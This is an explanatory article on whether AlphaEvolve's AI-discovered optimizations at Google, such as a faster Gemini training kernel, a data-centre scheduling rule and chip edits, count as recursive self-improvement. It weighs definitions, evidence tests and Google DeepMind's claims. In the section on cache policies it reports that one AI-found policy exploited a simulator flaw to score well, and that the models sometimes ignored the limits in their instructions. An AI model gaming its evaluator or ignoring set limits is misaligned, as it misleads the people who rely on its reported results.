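# Developer claims that AI-discovered optimizations mark the start of recursive self-improvement

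## What does it mean to call an optimization self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI development in ways that make it, or its successor, better at producing the next improvements. For decades people used the phrase to speculate about future machines, but developers now use it for work their systems already do. Much of the argument goes back to a result from May 2025, when Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which the company's Gemini language models write and improve computer programs. Google DeepMind's paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one of those programs shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had made its own underlying model slightly cheaper to train.

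Two days later, the commentator Alberto Romero hailed "the dawn of recursive AI" in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself* (2025). In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with the laboratory's faster recent progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). One could also see the same 1% as ordinary engineering, since programmers have long used computers to make computers faster. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what counts as recursive self-improvement.

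### Training runs, kernels and evaluators

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run adjusts those numbers. The model repeatedly predicts pieces of text, and after each round the training software measures how wrong the predictions were and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. Developers can get better performance from a run by buying more computing power or through algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance.

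Most of the arithmetic in a run consists of a few operations repeated an enormous number of times, mainly multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on an AI chip. Speeding up a kernel shortens the run only in proportion to the kernel's share of the run time. If an operation takes up 5% of the run and an engineer cuts its time by a fifth, the whole run gets 1% shorter, and that 1% is called the end-to-end saving.

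AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding agent that looks for faster kernels, among other things. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two components. The generator, a language model, alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, an ordinary program that the user typically supplies, scores each new version automatically, and the generator then works from the high scorers to produce the next batch. Kernels are easy to evaluate because a computer can check that the answer is right and time how long it took. In the Gemini case, AlphaEvolve produced an AI-discovered optimization, which is a change to code, scheduling or chip design, found by an AI system, that lets the same work be done with less time or computing power.

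### Good's argument and what it needs

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he wrote, such a machine "could design even better machines". He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

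The argument needs more steps than Good spelled out. Someone has to build a machine good enough at design to take over from people. Good stated this condition in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where the explosion begins only with a machine that is "good enough". Its successor has to be better at designing, not merely at the tasks people wanted it for. The design has to become a working machine, with whatever factories, experiments and computing power that takes. And the gains must not shrink so fast that progress stalls, since gains that halve every time never add up to more than a fixed total, however many there are. Whether they shrink depends on the returns to research, meaning how much additional progress comes from additional research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

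The requirement that the successor be a better designer became central to the modern term. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who in 2001 and 2007 defined recursive self-improvement as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. In a later essay, Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much is gained by using thinking to make better thinkers.

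### Four levels of claim

Someone who describes an optimization as self-improvement may be claiming any of four things.

The most modest is assistance: AI improves part of what people use to build AI. Code is the usual example. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts Claude's share in writing the code of its developer, Anthropic, at 80% as of May 2026, counting code it co-wrote. Evidence for assistance is easy to come by, because one can measure the part in question with and without the AI's contribution. It is much harder to find the uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a laboratory's research compared with working without it. A large share of the code does not settle that. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), summarized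 Google DeepMind's own report on its Gemini 4 Argon model: AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's working code, and the report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. (The report drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, so it is not strong evidence against a speedup either.)

In a closed loop, the gain from an optimization reaches the model behind the tool that found it, as happened when Google used AlphaEvolve's faster kernel to train Gemini. An AI tool can assist development without closing the loop. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which frees computing power for anything Google runs, and a chatbot that helps a rival company write training code improves that company's model. Showing that the loop closed requires a record that the optimization was used to train a model and that the tool then ran on that model.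 Gains also take time to return and may shrink along the way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both effects mathematically, with a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity, and with only part of the potential gain surviving the development pipeline.

Compounding means that each gain makes the next one larger or faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and tests the modified versions, was built with this in mind. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) explains that the system keeps a modified agent, which takes part in the next round of modification. This makes compounding possible but doesn't show that it happens. A rising score doesn't show it either, because a fixed search procedure also finds better solutions when it runs longer, and a newer model may be stronger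 because of more chips and staff.

The cleanest check is the "swap test" in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026). An evaluator gives the earlier and later versions of the improver (the procedure that proposes changes) the same starting system and budget, then compares the successors they produce. If the later version's successors are better, the improver has become better at improving at least once. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) states a similar criterion in terms of work. A successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources, and this must hold across several generations. Chen, Zhu and Zheng set a still stricter standard for "compounding", a word they reserve for cases where repeated swap tests show the improver's gains growing.

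Few researchers run the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. A more common design lets the improver change in one full run and freezes it in another. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, recommends this type of control because any advantage over the frozen version shows that revising the improver helped. Chen, Zhu and Zheng agree that it shows this, but they do not think it isolates a better improver, because the system being improved also changes over a full run.

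To claim autonomy is to claim that the process runs without people directing it. The nearest published example is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training stage of a mid-sized language model (the tuning that follows the main run) for several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to data and training recipes, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports that it came 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. People had still chosen the objective and the space of options to search, so evidence for autonomy has to show who did what. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that anyone claiming autonomous self-improvement should specify how much humans were involved and at which points.

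Autonomy and compounding can each occur without the other. A system could complete four rounds of optimization without a human even if the fourth was no easier than the first, and a laboratory staffed by people could in principle speed up every year because its tools keep improving.

### Compilers, chips and chatbots

Older technology already has loops like these, which makes it a good test of the definition. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run, and many compilers can translate their own source code. Suppose an engineer adds a new optimization to one of them and has it compile itself. The resulting compiler runs faster because it has applied the optimization to its own code. When the faster version compiles the same source again, it produces the same program, bit for bit, which compiler builders use as a check for errors. The optimization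 improves the compiler only once, because a faster compiler applies its existing rules sooner but does not come up with new ones.

Chip-design software comes closer to self-improvement. It runs on processors that its earlier versions helped to design, and a faster processor lets it try more layouts in the same time, which can make the next chip better. This looks like at least mild compounding. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes chip designs in even its narrowest conception of recursive self-improvement, as long as AI systems produce them for the next generation of AI systems. One could exclude conventional design software because it isn't AI, though that seems a weak reason. More importantly, the process depends on people to write each new version of the software, build the factories and decide what to make.

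When an engineer asks a chatbot for training code, the chatbot is providing assistance. If the code is then used to train the chatbot's successor, this is also a closed loop, even though a person is involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the whole AI research system as the "self", and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise allows the process to run through a mixture of AI agents, people, evaluators and computers. But with so broad a "self", any laboratory whose staff use their own chatbot to work on the next model would qualify as a closed loop, so the definition has to depend mainly on compounding.

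AlphaEvolve differs from the compiler and the chatbot mainly in where the ideas come from and how they are selected. Engineers write a compiler's optimizations, and an engineer decides which of a chatbot's suggestions to keep. In AlphaEvolve, the models repeatedly propose candidates and the evaluator selects among them, without a person judging each one. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call this an "autonomous pipeline" in *AlphaEvolve*, the technical paper on the system. The search can also find ideas that nobody supplied, and a better Gemini should improve the search. The compiler has no similar way to turn one gain into a different and larger one.

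The kernel, though, can lead to self-improvement only indirectly. Cutting Gemini's cost by 1% does not make it more capable. Gemini becomes more capable if Google spends the saved computing power on a stronger model, and the loop yields a further gain only if that model then writes better programs inside AlphaEvolve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes more generally that systems of this type improve the efficiency of what they produce, but not of the research process behind them.

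People also do a lot of the work outside the pipeline. They supply the evaluator, a problem description and a starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, found that experts spent many months learning to frame problems so that the system arrived at valid solutions.

### Where two surveys draw the line

Two surveys from 2026, both preprints and both with the main title *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, try to bring order to the vocabulary. Chen, Wang and Qu, who mapped 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, separate bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and tends to converge. The open-ended kind also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, so that nothing outside the system anchors it. Nearly everything in their collection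 is bounded. (They use "closed loop" for a system that approves its own changes without human review, which is a form of autonomy in the terms above.)

Under this definition, AlphaEvolve's work on the kernel is bounded because the evaluator does not change. Yet Chen, Wang and Qu also call AlphaEvolve "the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development". The results they cite, such as faster kernels and simpler chip circuits, show that AI output is used in AI development, but not that one gain makes the next one larger.

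Drawing the line at the evaluator raises another problem. A laboratory could keep one fixed measure, such as the cost of training a model to a given score, and still complete each round of improvement faster than the last. Good would have recognized this as the process he described, but it would be bounded under Chen, Wang and Qu's definition. A system that rewrites its own standards of success, on the other hand, may fail to improve. The evidence Chen, Wang and Qu collect suggests that loops with no outside signal usually degrade.

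The other survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a criterion closer to Yudkowsky's. Gains in a system must strengthen the capacity to produce further gains, and repeated optimization alone does not establish that they do. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. This is the more useful test for AlphaEvolve because it depends on something measurable.

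Researchers' everyday use of the term is looser than either survey's. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that people who build software agents now apply it to loops that improve an external artifact, such as a prompt or a set of tools, while the model stays frozen. AlphaEvolve would have qualified under that usage before anyone trained a model with its kernel. To qualify under Wu and colleagues' usage, it would need to be compared with and without the benefit of its own earlier discoveries, and Google DeepMind's announcement includes no such comparison.

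## What did AlphaEvolve improve at Google, and by how much?

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it listed four improvements to Google's own computing systems: the faster Gemini kernel, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers, a speedup of an operation called attention, and a small edit to a chip design. The percentages in the announcement run from 0.7% to 32.5%, but some are overall savings and others apply to a single operation. A 0.7% saving across all Google's computers may well be worth more than a 32.5% speedup of one kernel.

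### How the search works

A person first writes a program that does the job, even if badly. It can be as crude as a few functions that always return the same number. Comments in the code mark the only parts AlphaEvolve may change. The person also writes the evaluator, usually a Python function that returns one or more scores, and can add background material such as equations or research papers.

AlphaEvolve then works in a loop. It picks one program from its database to modify and puts it in a prompt with several other past programs for inspiration, all the programs' scores, and the user's instructions. To get more varied ideas, it can also randomly change the prompt's wording or have a model write some of the instructions.

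Next, language models propose edits. For the results in its white paper, Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and produces many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is more capable and produces fewer but better ones. A model usually responds with passages of code to replace and the new code for each, so it can make a small change to a program of several hundred lines without rewriting all of it.

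Many edits break the program or make it worse, so the evaluator can start with tests that take little computing time. A candidate moves on to a harder test only if it did well enough on the easier ones. The later tests can take much longer. It is feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single candidate because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of them, while FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of this type, used millions.

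The scored program then goes into the database, which holds more than the top scorers. If every candidate descended from the current best program, the search could get stuck where no small edit helps, even though a different program would have led further. Google DeepMind therefore borrowed from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs by some feature, such as length, and keeps the best in each category. Island models let several groups of programs evolve separately for a while. Later prompts can then draw on programs that are good in different ways.

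Google DeepMind tested which parts of this design matter by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when the models always started from the original program instead of building on earlier finds. Replacing the mix of Flash and Pro with a single small model, which the researchers tried on only one of the problems, also made results worse. This suggests that AlphaEvolve can benefit from a better Gemini, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. However, the experiment was small, with three runs per setting, and it did not compare an older Gemini with its successor.

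Google's infrastructure problems are probably easier to set up than the mathematical ones in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, because engineers already measure running time and wasted capacity.

### Scheduling jobs in data centers

Google's data centers run on Borg, the software that decides which machine gets which job. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, and since no new job fits, that idle capacity is wasted, or "stranded" in Google's term. Borg finds the machines with room for a job, then ranks them using a scoring rule and other criteria. AlphaEvolve searched for a better scoring rule. Because the rule only ranks machines that can take the job, a bad one could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that can't run it.

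The rule it found is very short. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. The two fractions add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. The rule therefore favors machines on which the job would use up processors and memory in the same proportion. Suppose a job would take half of the free processors and half of the free memory on one machine, which gives a score of −3. On another machine with the same processors but twice the free memory, the score is −3.25. The job goes to the machine with less memory, and the other machine keeps its spare memory for a job that needs it.

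Google DeepMind ran the search in a simulator of its data centers, using past records of jobs and machines. It then compared the new rule with the one in production on recent data that the search had not used. The new rule did better, so Google rolled it out across its fleet. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulated gain. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. It had been running for over a year by the time of the announcement.

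This is probably the best supported of the four results, because Google compared the new rule with one in actual use and measured the effect on the whole system after deployment. It is less relevant to self-improvement. The published rule covers only ordinary processors and memory, not the specialized chips that do most of the computation in training Gemini, so the 0.7% is not evidence of extra capacity for training.

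### The Gemini kernel

To multiply two large matrices, an AI chip cuts them into smaller blocks called tiles, because only a small part of the data fits in the fast memory next to its arithmetic units. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends too much time moving data, and if they are too large, they don't fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip and the compiler.

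Engineers can have a computer try many tile sizes, but they have to repeat this whenever the shapes change. They can instead write a general rule that picks a good size for any shape, which takes a lot of expertise. AlphaEvolve searched for such a rule. It could change only how the kernel divides up the multiplication, so every candidate still computed the right answer.

For the evaluator, Google DeepMind collected matrix shapes from real use of the kernel. AlphaEvolve tried to minimize the running time on half of them, measured on real Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips), and the researchers kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the existing one, which experts had designed. Google DeepMind reports a "corresponding" 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time, and the new rule is in production.

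Both figures are credible, but the 23% is reported in more detail. Google DeepMind does not say which version of Gemini the 1% refers to, or whether anyone timed a full training run with and without the new rule. The researchers may instead have calculated the 1% from the kernel's share of the run.

Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve saves engineers time, but its accounts differ on how much. In the white paper, it describes a few days of automated experiments replacing "several months" of engineering work. In the announcement, it puts the work replaced at "weeks". Either would be a large saving for kernel engineers, but Google DeepMind supports neither figure with a record of how long a comparable project took.

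### Attention code and a chip circuit

A language model uses an operation called attention to compute how much each piece of the text matters to the others. Most developers implement it with FlashAttention, a method that reduces how much data moves in and out of memory. Google's engineers write FlashAttention as a kernel, which a compiler named XLA translates in several stages. AlphaEvolve worked on the intermediate code that XLA produces. People rarely edit this code by hand because it exists mainly to help them find bugs.

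AlphaEvolve sped up the FlashAttention kernel by 32%, according to Google DeepMind's white paper, or by "up to" 32.5%, according to the announcement. The surrounding code, which prepares the inputs and processes the outputs, became 15% faster. Both figures are relative to the unmodified code that the XLA compiler had generated for one model on GPUs, the chips that most AI companies other than Google rely on. Google DeepMind describes this code as already highly optimized, but it did not report a comparison with the best hand-written FlashAttention code for the same chips. The result therefore shows that AlphaEvolve improved on a compiler's output, not that it beat the specialists who write such kernels directly.

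The speedup also does not directly affect training, because Google uses the model for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Google DeepMind checked every candidate on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper does not report that Google deployed it, and presents the use of such edits in compilers as a future possibility.

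The edit to the chip design is the smallest of the four results. AlphaEvolve looked for ways to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. It found some unnecessary bits to remove from the circuit's description in Verilog, a language chip designers use. TPU designers verified the change, and Google integrated it into an upcoming chip.

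Google DeepMind gives no figure for the area or power saved, and it acknowledges that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, although having the change in the source code early can be useful. The result mostly shows that AlphaEvolve can make a correct edit in the language that chip designers use.

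### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

The 23% and the 1% describe the same change, so one can use them to estimate how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up. If a kernel accounts for a share p of the run and becomes s times as fast, the run gets shorter by

p × (1 − 1/s)

of its original length. "23% faster" most naturally means 1.23 times the speed. The kernel then needs 1/1.23, or about 81.3%, of the time it needed before, which saves 18.7%. To shorten the whole run by 1%, it must have taken up 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of the run. Some engineers would use the same words for a 23% cut in running time, and in that case the share was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%.

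So even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5%. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part originally took.

The estimate is rough. Google's 1% could be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which puts the kernel's share of the run between roughly 2% and 8%. The 23% is an average, and a real training run may use some matrix shapes far more than others. Still, the kernel is not a large part of the run under any reading of the two numbers.

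To shorten training by 10% with speedups of the same size, AlphaEvolve would have to improve kernels that together take up more than half of the run, though even 1% of a very expensive run can be a lot of money. The same formula applies to the FlashAttention result. If attention took up a tenth of the time the model needed to answer a request, a kernel running at 1.325 times its old speed would cut the total time by about 2.5%. The actual share isn't public, so the end-to-end saving can't be calculated from the 32.5% speedup.

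### Google's report a year later

In May 2026, Google DeepMind published an overview of what AlphaEvolve had done since its launch. According to the overview, AlphaEvolve had gone from a pilot project to a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and one of its circuit designs had become part of the chip. There are no numbers for the circuit's benefit, and it is unclear whether the circuit is new or the one from the year before.

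Spanner, Google's distributed database, stores new data in batches and later merges them, so it writes the same data to storage more than once. In the overview, Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging and reduced the ratio of data written to data received by 20%. It does not describe the workload or how it measured the reduction.

Two other claims in the overview are easier to check because they closely match research papers whose first authors are thanked there. One is that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, work that would previously have taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps data close to the processor, and a replacement policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write such policies for a simulated processor and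 scored them by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

The two-day search used recordings of programs from Google's data centers. Its best policy completed 8.2% more instructions per cycle than a simple standard policy, which discards whatever has gone unused the longest. The best earlier policy completed 2.9% more, and the difference is the 5.3% improvement that Gupta and colleagues report. These results are with prefetching on, which means the processor loads data before a program needs it. With prefetching off, the difference was about 3 percentage points.

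The competition on these recordings was fairly weak. Researchers had developed the leading policy, Mockingjay, on different programs, and on Google's it did worse than the simple standard policy. On the usual benchmark, where researchers have competed for years, AlphaEvolve took 18 days to beat Mockingjay by 0.9%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this was still 3 to 5 times faster than people, based on development times that the creators of earlier policies gave them. A follow-up paper, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), attributes the two results to less than a month of autonomous search, which seems a fairer summary than "two days".

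The search time also excludes a good deal of human work. Gupta and colleagues had to check by hand whether the policies were realistic to build, since the models occasionally ignored the limits in their instructions. One early policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but the researchers found that it exploited a flaw in the simulator. Writes that the policy sent past the cache disappeared, so the simulated processor spent no time on them. The researchers tested the final policies on longer recordings than the search had used, but these came from the same 11 workloads, and all of the results are from simulations.

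The other claim is that AlphaEvolve contributed to compiler strategies that shrink software by nearly 9%. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the underlying result. A compiler can inline a function, which means replacing a call to it with a copy of its code. This often makes a program longer, but it can also make it shorter, for instance if the original function is then no longer needed. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for deciding when to inline.

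Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the new rule reduced size by an average of 8.79% compared with the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. Google's existing neural network for the same decision achieved 8.52%, so the new rule's gain over it is around 0.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues point out that the new rule is 143 lines of readable code, which engineers can ship and maintain like any other part of the compiler, although it handles only size, not speed.

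Making programs faster was harder. Chen and colleagues first ran the search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from a rule that never inlines anything, and the results leveled off 2.4% behind LLVM's standard rule. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro and the same starting point, the search only matched the standard rule. It beat that rule, by 0.61%, only after the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found.

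This is a rare comparison of how AlphaEvolve performs with successive Gemini models, and the result is consistent with the idea that a better model improves the search. But it covers only one task, and the search with Gemini 3 Pro ran for more rounds (100 versus 60). Google may well have used AlphaEvolve's kernel to train one or both of these models, but Chen and colleagues don't discuss this. Even if it did, a 1% reduction in training time could explain very little of the difference between two generations of Gemini.

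Chen and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on XLA, the compiler from the FlashAttention work, which brings it closer to AI training. One new rule for choosing between equivalent versions of a program lowered the estimated cost by 7% compared with human-designed rules. Another, for splitting an AI model across many chips, performed about as well as the top entries in a public contest. These results are preliminary, and the researchers do not report a saving in any training run.

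### Customers' results and the general release

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025. On July 9, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that any Google Cloud customer could use it. AlphaEvolve sends candidates to customers, who run the evaluator themselves and send back the scores.

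The customer result most relevant to AI development comes from Klarna, a payments company. Its engineers report that AlphaEvolve doubled the throughput of one of their largest machine-learning training pipelines and improved the model's quality. The search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. The doubling is hard to compare with Google's 1% gain because AlphaEvolve adjusted a single kernel at Google that experts had already tuned, whereas it could apparently restructure much of Klarna's pipeline. The statement that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote also does not include how efficient Klarna's pipeline was before.

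Klarna's result is also assistance rather than a closed loop, since AlphaEvolve doesn't run on Klarna's model. The same is true of Schrödinger, a chemistry software company. Google DeepMind reports that Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to get a roughly fourfold speedup in training and running models that predict the forces between atoms.

The customers' figures deserve more caution than Google's measurements of its own systems. Google selected them for a sales announcement, where a failed project would probably not appear, and gave few details about baselines. Some are also imprecise. In May, Google DeepMind credited the advertising company WPP with accuracy gains of 10%, but the WPP data scientist whom Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quoted in July put them at 5% to 10%, depending on the use. Other customers gave no number. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, used AlphaEvolve to write kernels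 for its Frontier supercomputer and called the work an encouraging first step.

In everything Google has published about AlphaEvolve over these 14 months, the only figure for a shorter Gemini training run is the original 1%. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), published when AlphaEvolve became available to selected customers, repeated the 23% and the 1%. The overview of May 2026 and the release announcement of July 2026 include neither. Google may have found further savings and not published them, since companies often keep details of model training private.

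## What has Google DeepMind claimed about these results?

Google DeepMind's claims about self-improvement grew much broader between May 2025 and November 2026. In 2025 it claimed a 1% saving from one kernel. By late 2026 its head was crediting recursive self-improvement with gains across a generation of Gemini models, but he gave no figure or method. The staff who made these claims were mostly careful to acknowledge how much of the work people still did, and some of the boldest wording came from journalists.

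### The announcement and the white paper

In its announcement of May 14, 2025, Google DeepMind listed what AlphaEvolve had made more efficient, "including training the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself", but did not use the term "self-improvement". In the white paper, it went a little further and described the kernel's deployment as a novel case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process".

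This is a claim of a closed loop, although "its own" is imprecise. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0 models that had already finished training, so the faster kernel could only help train later models. The white paper's discussion section more precisely refers to "future versions" of the models behind AlphaEvolve. The white paper documents that Google put the kernel into production, but not the last step of the loop, in which AlphaEvolve runs on a model trained with that kernel, although this has probably happened since.

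The white paper's discussion section also describes the gains as "moderate" and the feedback loops for improving the next AlphaEvolve as "on the order of months", which is the paper's only assessment of the loop's size and speed. Google DeepMind does not explain why the loops take months, but most of the delay presumably lies outside AlphaEvolve. The automated experiments behind the kernel rule took days. Engineers then had to deploy the rule, Google had to train a model with it, and AlphaEvolve had to switch to that model. A better AlphaEvolve would directly shorten only the search for the rule.

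Google DeepMind suggests a second way for AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini. AlphaEvolve makes and tests thousands of attempts, so it gets results that Gemini can't get in one. Google could train the next Gemini to reach that standard more directly, which researchers call distillation. AlphaEvolve would then start its searches with a stronger model, and Google DeepMind thinks this would likely improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. Distillation comes much closer to compounding than the kernel does, since it would make Gemini more capable and not just cheaper to train. However, the white paper only proposes distillation, as a "natural next step".

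Compounding also requires AlphaEvolve to get better as Gemini does. According to the white paper, it "performs increasingly better as the underlying LLM improves", and Google DeepMind said in the announcement that it expects this to continue, especially as models get better at coding. The white paper's experiment compared the usual mix of models only with a single small one, which can show a difference in performance but not the trend that "increasingly" implies.

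Both texts also claim, less prominently, that AlphaEvolve helps researchers work faster. The announcement credits AlphaEvolve with accelerating "research velocity", and the white paper credits the new kernel rule with improving the Gemini team's "research and engineering velocity". Both base this on the time saved on tuning kernels. In 2026, Google DeepMind's staff talked mostly about this kind of speed and much less about training time.

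In the white paper, Google DeepMind predicted that successes like these would persuade more people to write evaluators for their own problems, which would lead to more discoveries. Judging by the later work on databases, caches and compilers, this has happened to some extent. This is a feedback loop of a sort, but it depends on engineers deciding to take on new problems.

### Interviews around the launch

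VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, published on the day of the announcement, says in the reporter's own words that AlphaEvolve "improved the very systems that power itself". Alexander Novikov, one of the lead researchers, told the outlet that his team looked for "critical pieces" to accelerate, and that the 23% kernel gain "translated into 1% end-to-end savings". The phrase "end-to-end" confirms that the 1% refers to Gemini's training as a whole, but it doesn't show how the researchers arrived at the figure.

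Novikov also told VentureBeat that automatic evaluators provide "fast and reliable feedback loops to improve the system". These loops differ from the one that leads back to Gemini, because the evaluators' scores guide AlphaEvolve's search but don't change Gemini.

Novikov and his colleague Matej Balog also appeared that day on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The chapter list in Metacast's *Google AlphaEvolve* (2025) includes "Recursive Self-Improvement", a term Google DeepMind had left out of its announcement. According to the episode's show notes on the website VoiceRank, the feedback loop exists but currently operates on "a timescale of months", which matches the white paper.

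According to the notes, AlphaEvolve also "is not autonomous research", because people set up each problem and interpret the results. Novikov reportedly considers this back-and-forth the whole point, since it improves people's questions as much as the answers. If the notes are accurate, the researchers claimed a slow closed loop but denied that the research was autonomous. The wording is the note-writer's, however, so it doesn't show exactly how strongly either researcher put this.

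The following week, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin discussed AI progress at Google's I/O conference. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, records Brin's guess that better algorithms would matter even more than more computing power. Brin gave the example of simulating how bodies attract each other by gravity, where he said algorithms had contributed more than decades of faster chips. If he is right, a system that discovers algorithms could be very valuable to an AI developer, though his point applies equally to algorithms that people discover.

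Hassabis was more cautious about what AI could do for research. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of abilities of the human brain, might need "one or two more new breakthroughs". He also told Kantrowitz that existing systems could not yet propose a significant mathematical conjecture or a new theory in physics. His view is consistent with AI optimizing many parts of AI development, but it is hard to reconcile with AI taking over the research.

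### "TPU brains" and "TPU bodies"

By May 2026, Google DeepMind's claims had extended to hardware. In an overview that month, it quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit that AlphaEvolve had proposed for Google's next AI chips. Dean said the design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon, and he called this "the latest example of TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The "brains" are presumably Gemini models running on TPUs, and the "bodies" are the chips.

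Dean's remark describes another closed loop if Google uses the new chips for Gemini. This loop must be slower than the one through the kernel, because chip design is a process "often spanning years", according to Google DeepMind's white paper. Dean said "helping", which implies that engineers do the rest of the design, and he did not suggest that one circuit improvement makes the next easier to find.

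Dean was probably describing a new design rather than the 2025 circuit, because Google DeepMind had called the earlier edit a "simple code rewrite", which doesn't sound counterintuitive.

The overview ends with a forecast that the next breakthroughs will come from "algorithms that can learn, evolve and optimize themselves". In a short post on Google's main blog, Pushmeet Kohli, who coordinated the AlphaEvolve research program, listed uses such as correcting errors in DNA sequencing and predicting disasters, then wrote of bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more real-world challenges. AlphaEvolve improves these algorithms, so they don't improve themselves, and more accurate DNA sequencing doesn't improve Gemini. None of the four levels applies to them. "Self-improving" here seems to be a loose description of an automated search.

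Hassabis also used an even more loaded term that year, "the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he interprets it as "the era that we're in". Many writers use the term for the point at which self-improving machines advance beyond human understanding. On Hassabis's broader definition, the singularity could be underway without any self-improvement.

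### Kilpatrick's feedback loop

In an episode of The Pomp Podcast published on September 16, 2026, Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, discussed self-improvement in research generally rather than particular discoveries. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report, he said the company was already starting to see a loop in which AI systems become more useful for building other AI systems. He suggested that the other leading laboratories were seeing it too.

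Playtech explains that models can help researchers write code, design experiments, test systems, discover algorithms and evaluate results, and that the next model may then be better at the same tasks. Such help counts as recursive self-improvement in this sense if it contributes to the next Gemini, even if no model changes its own code or parameters. AlphaEvolve is one of many tools that could contribute in this way.

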